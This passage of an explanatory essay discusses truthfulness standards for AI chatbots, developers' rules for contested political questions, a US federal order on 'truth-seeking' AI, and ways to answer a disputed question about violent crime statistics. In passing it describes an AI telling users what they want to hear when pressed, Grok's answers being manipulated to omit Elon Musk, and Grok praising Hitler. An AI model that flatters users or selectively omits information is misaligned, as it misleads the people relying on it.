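They therefore prefer a standard of truthfulness, which the deluded model fails. But somebody then has to decide what is true. To make the job manageable, they would penalise only "negligent falsehoods", statements that AI systems of the time should have recognised as unacceptably likely to be false. They would allow almost any answer that expresses uncertainty on a question the judges can't settle, such as whether minimum wages reduce employment, and penalise only overconfident answers.

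This lets the judges avoid many rulings, but they still have to decide which questions are unsettled. Economists can disagree about the minimum wage without anyone being obviously careless. But when the question is whether fraud decided the 2020 election, one side thinks it is settled and the other thinks it is open. If the judges demand caveats about fraud, Ruth will say they have given in to a falsehood, and if they don't, Carl will say they have taken her side.

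Evans and colleagues think people may lose trust in the standard itself if supposedly truthful AI systems say things that much of the audience thinks are false. They compare this to Fox News losing the trust of some of Donald Trump's supporters when it called the 2020 election for Joe Biden.

### Where the judges come back

In practice, a developer can't avoid this dispute by training a chatbot only for honesty, because people make judgements about what is true at several points in building it.

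They do so when they choose and correct its training material. OpenAI trained GPT-3, an early language model, mainly to predict the next word in text from the web, and it learned common errors from that text. In one test, it answered that smashing a mirror brings seven years of bad luck, and that cold weather shows global warming is a hoax. Developers can train such errors out by having people rate the answers, but the model then learns from the raters' beliefs, so a developer whose raters all agreed with Carl would get a different chatbot.

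Developers now use AI as graders too, but the graders can also disagree about what counts as even-handed. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes using OpenAI's GPT-5 to check the marks that Claude had given chatbots for even-handedness, on a sample of 250 prompts. The two graders differed most over Meta's Llama 4. The researchers had to look at the answers themselves to understand why, and found that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of answers as even-handed when one of them seemed helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

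OpenAI runs its own tests for political bias. *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views* complains that the company never defines "bias", although its tests check for things such as one-sided coverage of contested topics. A grader can't spot one-sided coverage without first deciding whether the topic is contested and what the other side is.

Tests of an AI's accuracy need an answer key, which has the same weakness as the keys in the experiments that paid people for correct answers. Testing an AI with Peterson and Iyengar's key on the origin of the coronavirus would measure how well it repeats the scientific consensus of 2020. Evans and colleagues recommend that judges treat many of their rulings as provisional and keep reviewing them.

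A tester can check an AI's honesty, at least in part, without an answer key, so Carl and Ruth could accept the result. The tester could ask the AI whether the states certified the election, then ask again after mentioning that the user is sure 22 of them refused. If the answer changes although the user has offered no evidence, the AI is probably telling people what they want to hear. But this test would miss a model that gave the same false answer to everyone.

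An AI can be honest, and truthful as Evans and colleagues define it, and still leave things out, because both standards nearly always allow silence. According to PolitiFact, X users discovered in February 2025 that someone had manipulated Grok's answers about who spreads misinformation so that it wouldn't name Elon Musk. Every name Grok did give could have been correct. Evans and colleagues suggest that users protect themselves by asking follow-up questions, such as whether a day of independent research would change their minds. That works if the AI answers truthfully and the user already suspects something is missing.

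### What the developers tell their models

Developers publish some of the rules they want their models to follow. OpenAI's are in its Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the company's "formal framework for model behavior". TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook so ChatGPT can engage with more* quotes an earlier version, under which ChatGPT should focus on factual accuracy while "fairly representing significant viewpoints from reliable sources". According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company clarified in August 2026 how its models should handle false or unsupported premises. Someone who asks why 22 states refused to certify an election is assuming that they refused, and a model that only explains the states' reasons has accepted that disputed claim.

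Some of these rules are defaults. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by thezvi, lists the instruction to take an objective point of view as a "user-level" rule in the February 2025 version. OpenAI explains that users and developers can override most of the guidelines, so an app built on a neutral model need not be neutral. He and colleagues similarly gave the same OpenAI model opposite political slants.

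Anthropic wants Claude to avoid unsolicited political opinions, to be accurate and comprehensive on any topic, and to be able to describe each side's views in terms that side would recognise. Where there is no "empirical or moral consensus", Claude should try to represent several perspectives. This covers disagreements over facts as well as values, but a loud minority wouldn't automatically get equal space.

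Al Jazeera's *As millions adopt Grok to fact-check, misinformation abounds* reports that Musk wanted Grok to ignore political correctness and be suspicious of mainstream sources. It also says Grok lacked the guidelines other models have for politically sensitive questions. The report is from 2025, and xAI can change Grok's instructions at any time.

| Developer | Rule for contested questions | What somebody has to decide first |
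|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Represent significant viewpoints from reliable sources | Which viewpoints are significant and which sources are reliable |
| Anthropic | Represent several perspectives where consensus is lacking | Whether there is a consensus, and whose agreement counts |
| xAI, in 2025 | Be suspicious of mainstream sources | Which sources are mainstream, and what to trust instead |

All three companies have to decide whom to believe, and they do it differently. The difference matters mainly when a large group of people distrusts the usual sources. On most questions, reliable sources, scientific consensus and even most sceptics of the mainstream agree.

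That happened with Grok's answer about political violence in June 2025. Musk faulted Grok for relying on the mainstream press, although it had hedged heavily. The Independent quotes Grok citing the January 6 attack on the Capitol and the 2019 mass shooting in El Paso. According to Gizmodo, Grok also wrote that both sides increasingly justify violence and that right-wing attacks account for most deadly incidents, citing Reuters and the GAO, the US Congress's audit office. It added that biased reporting may skew perceptions, and that attribution is disputed because people define violence differently.

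This was close to the careful answer that Evans and colleagues would allow on a controversial question, and it didn't satisfy Musk. He objected that the answer was false, not that it was badly defined, so the dispute was factual, and caveats don't resolve factual disputes. Some of his complaint could still be about definitions, since a count of deaths and a count of damaged buildings might give different answers. Grok gave no figures in the passages that Gizmodo and The Independent quote, and neither did Musk.

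On 4 July Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok. Within days Grok was praising Hitler, and xAI temporarily took it offline. PolitiFact attributes Grok's repeated failures to its training material and instructions. This doesn't show that xAI retrained Grok to change its answer on violence, but it does show that honesty would give little protection if an owner wanted to do so. Musk could have his engineers train Grok until it believed that the left had been more violent, and Grok would then be honest in saying so.

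### "Truth-seeking" under federal contract

On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which applies to the large language models that federal agencies buy. Fortune (2025) reports that the order bars models that "sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas" and names diversity, equity and inclusion initiatives as a threat to reliable AI.

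The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees how agencies carry out the president's policies, issued guidance in December. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) repeats the order's two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" forbids developers to intentionally build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

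Few people would object to most of this wording, and Claude's and OpenAI's rules set much the same standards. Deciding whether a given model complies is harder, and OMB leaves that to each agency.

An agency must ask the vendor for four things: an acceptable use policy, a document describing the model or its data, resources to help people use the model, and a way for them to report bad outputs. It could collect all four without asking the model any questions. It can also request the model's instructions for handling incomplete or contradictory information, or the results of the vendor's own tests for bias. OMB provides no list of correct answers and no common test, so two agencies could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

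An agency can still end a vendor's contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation of the principles. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to write the principles into their purchasing policies and give staff a way to report outputs that break them. So an official who thinks a chatbot's answer about climate change or crime is ideological has some power to get it changed, if the agency agrees.

The arrangement was still in use in May 2026, when the Department of Energy (2026) stated in guidance that agencies must enforce both principles when they buy language models. OMB's memo expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it. It doesn't apply to national security systems, though OMB encourages agencies to follow it there. It also doesn't regulate what chatbots tell the public, but vendors might find it cheaper to adjust one model for everybody than to keep a separate one for the government.

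Evans and colleagues worried that politicians would appoint sympathetic judges of truth, and that the judges' early rulings would persist. They thought several judging bodies might help. The American system has many, but they all work for one government. Since trust in federal agencies depends partly on who controls them, a federal stamp of truthfulness would probably reassure whichever party held the White House and worry the other. This would be a dispute over authority, and it could arise even if the agencies never approved a false answer.

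### Did violent crime fall?

Suppose someone asks an AI whether violent crime in the United States fell between 2021 and 2022. The country measures it in two main ways. The FBI adds up the crimes that police forces report to it. The Bureau of Justice Statistics surveys about 240,000 people a year and asks whether they have been victims of crime, including crimes they never reported to the police.

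In October 2023 the FBI estimated that violent crime had fallen by 1.7%. The survey had found a rise of about 42%, from 16.5 to 23.5 violent crimes per 1,000 people aged 12 or over. A year later the FBI revised its estimates, which then showed a rise as well. In the meantime the question had become partisan, and Democrats tended to cite the FBI and Republicans the survey.

An AI that relied on the FBI's first estimate might have given a bare ruling:

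> Yes. Violent crime fell slightly in 2022.

This answer is quick and clear, and it suits a reader who just wants to know. An AI that believed the answer would have been honest in giving it. But a reader couldn't tell from it that a large government survey pointed the other way, or which source to blame when the FBI changed its figures. A reader who distrusts the AI also has no other basis for judging the answer.

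The AI could instead attribute each claim to its source:

The FBI first estimated that violent crime fell by 1.7%, but the Justice Department's survey of crime victims found that it rose by about 42%.

Both sentences are true whatever happened to crime, and they stayed true after the FBI's revision. Republicans and Democrats could accept them without giving up their opinions, and so could Omar, since the AI hasn't ruled on anything. But it hasn't answered the question either. A reader might conclude that nobody knows, or that the truth lies halfway between the two figures, although the sources measure different things. The AI also chose which two sources to mention.

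This balance does little harm with crime figures, because both sources are serious. It would do much more harm with the Threads post. The sentence "PolitiFact says the states certified the election, while a Threads user says 22 of them will not" accurately reports who said what, but it makes a silly claim look respectable. An AI can avoid this false balance only by judging one source to be better than the other.

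An answer that gives the evidence and its limits might read:

An honest AI probably cannot simply report facts. The FBI first estimated that violent crime fell by 1.7%, but later revised this to a rise. A national survey of crime victims also found a rise, from 16.5 to 23.5 violent crimes per 1,000 people aged 12 or over. The FBI counts only crimes known to police, while the survey also covers unreported crimes and minor assaults but leaves out murder. The size of the rise is uncertain, partly because many police forces sent the FBI no data for 2021.

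This is the most useful of the three. It gives a clear answer, and a reader who disagrees can say which step is wrong. It gives readers on both sides something they may trust, like the document that brought Anna and Ben close to agreement. It also explains why the two sources might differ, which the attributed report left readers to guess.

This answer also has drawbacks. "Probably not" is still a ruling, and someone who thinks both agencies falsify their figures will learn little from the rest. Each added detail is another choice that a critic can call slanted. Evans and colleagues point out that people find constant caveats irritating, so developers have a commercial reason to cut them. At about 470 characters, the answer is also slightly too long to match Grok's replies on X, which PolitiFact says are often under 450.
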